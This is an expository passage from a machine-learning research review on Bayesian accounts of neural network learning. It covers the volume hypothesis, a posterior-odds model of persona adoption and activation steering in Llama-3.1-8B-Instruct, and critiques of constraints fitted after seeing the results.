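Wurgaft and colleagues start from a prior over weight settings, so their derivation would describe training directly if gradient descent reached each solution in proportion to its posterior probability. The volume hypothesis, a related idea that researchers have tested on image classifiers, holds that among the weight settings with no training errors, those that generalize well take up far more space than the others. If so, a setting chosen at random from those with no training errors should do about as well as one found by gradient descent. Choosing a setting this way is the same as sampling from a posterior with a uniform prior and a likelihood of 1 for settings with no training errors and 0 for all others.

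In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) try to reconcile two conflicting results. Peleg and Hein drew random weights until a network correctly classified a training set of up to 32 examples, and found that the resulting networks generalized worse than trained ones. Yang and colleagues used larger datasets and found that typical low-loss networks often did as well as trained ones or better.

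Pakman and colleagues studied networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1. They used a sampling method from statistical physics to estimate how many weight settings had each combination of training and test accuracy. For their basic network on handwritten digits, the test accuracies were:

| Training images | Typical setting with no training errors | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
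| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |

The gap shrank with more data in most of their comparisons, which covered three networks and two datasets. With 600 images, it was still 5 to 14 percentage points. Gradient descent did not behave like a random sample in any of these cases, and the difference was largest when data were scarce. A 2021 paper led by Chris Mingard had argued that the two are similar, but under strong assumptions such as infinitely wide networks.

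The comparison used small image classifiers and covered only solutions with equal training error, whereas M and G have different losses. The results still make it risky to assume that a transformer's early preference for G comes from volume alone.

### Posterior odds in a language model

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, applied posterior odds to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta language model. They showed the model up to 128 yes-or-no questions with the answers a particular persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist, would give. They then measured how likely it was to answer a new question as that persona would. In some runs they also steered the model by adding to its hidden states a direction that separates the persona's answers from the opposite ones.

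In their account, the log odds that the model adopts the persona are a sum of three parts:

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{persona})}{P(\text{not persona})} = b + a\,v + g\,t^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $t$ is the number of examples, $v$ is the steering strength, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The examples supply evidence, while steering changes the prior odds. At steering strengths left out of the fit, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities, averaged over five personas. Most of those strengths would have fallen between fitted ones, so this tests interpolation.

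The result supports the lower level of the hierarchical model, where the context changes the probabilities of tasks. The competing hypotheses are personas, which correspond to individual tasks rather than to M and G. The experiment doesn't test how training shifts the balance between strategies, since the model's weights stayed fixed and $b$ summarizes the result of training without explaining it. Even the updating on context isn't fully Bayesian, because an ideal learner would gain the same amount of evidence from each independent example on average ($\alpha = 0$), while this formula makes later examples count less.

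Yan and colleagues found a matching pattern inside the same model. As the number of statements from one persona grew from 0 to 128, the internal coefficient for that persona rose from 1/3 to 0.95. Nobody can calculate the correct posterior for such statements, so the comparison is only qualitative.

### Constraints chosen after the fact

Critics of rational analysis in cognitive science object that a theorist can make almost any behavior look optimal by adding constraints after seeing it, such as limits on memory or computation. The objection has some force here because Wurgaft and colleagues already knew about the task-diversity threshold and transience when they chose a simplicity prior and slow learning as their constraints. The exponent $\beta$ and the hand-enlarged code for G also improved the match.

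Their main defence is that the constraints also predict held-out checkpoints, which would be unexpected if the constraints merely redescribed the fitted networks. This argument is sound in principle but weaker in practice, because most of the held-out checkpoints came from runs used in the fit.

A better reply is that the formula rules out some outcomes. When M has the lower loss on the training tasks, its log odds can only rise, so a network should never move from M to G during training. But in experiments by Yan and colleagues, networks with three common tasks and many rare ones were closer to M early in training and closer to G later.

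The framework can accommodate this by adding a third predictor that stores only the three common tasks. Its code would be short and it would fit 90% of the training sequences well, so it could lead early, before G and eventually M overtook it. That explanation is plausible, but it comes after the result. Researchers could test it by calculating when G should take over for a different share of common tasks, and only then training the networks. Feder and Urbanke worked in this order. They derived the ideal predictor's behavior from the training distribution alone and then measured the trained transformer, so they had no constraint left to adjust.
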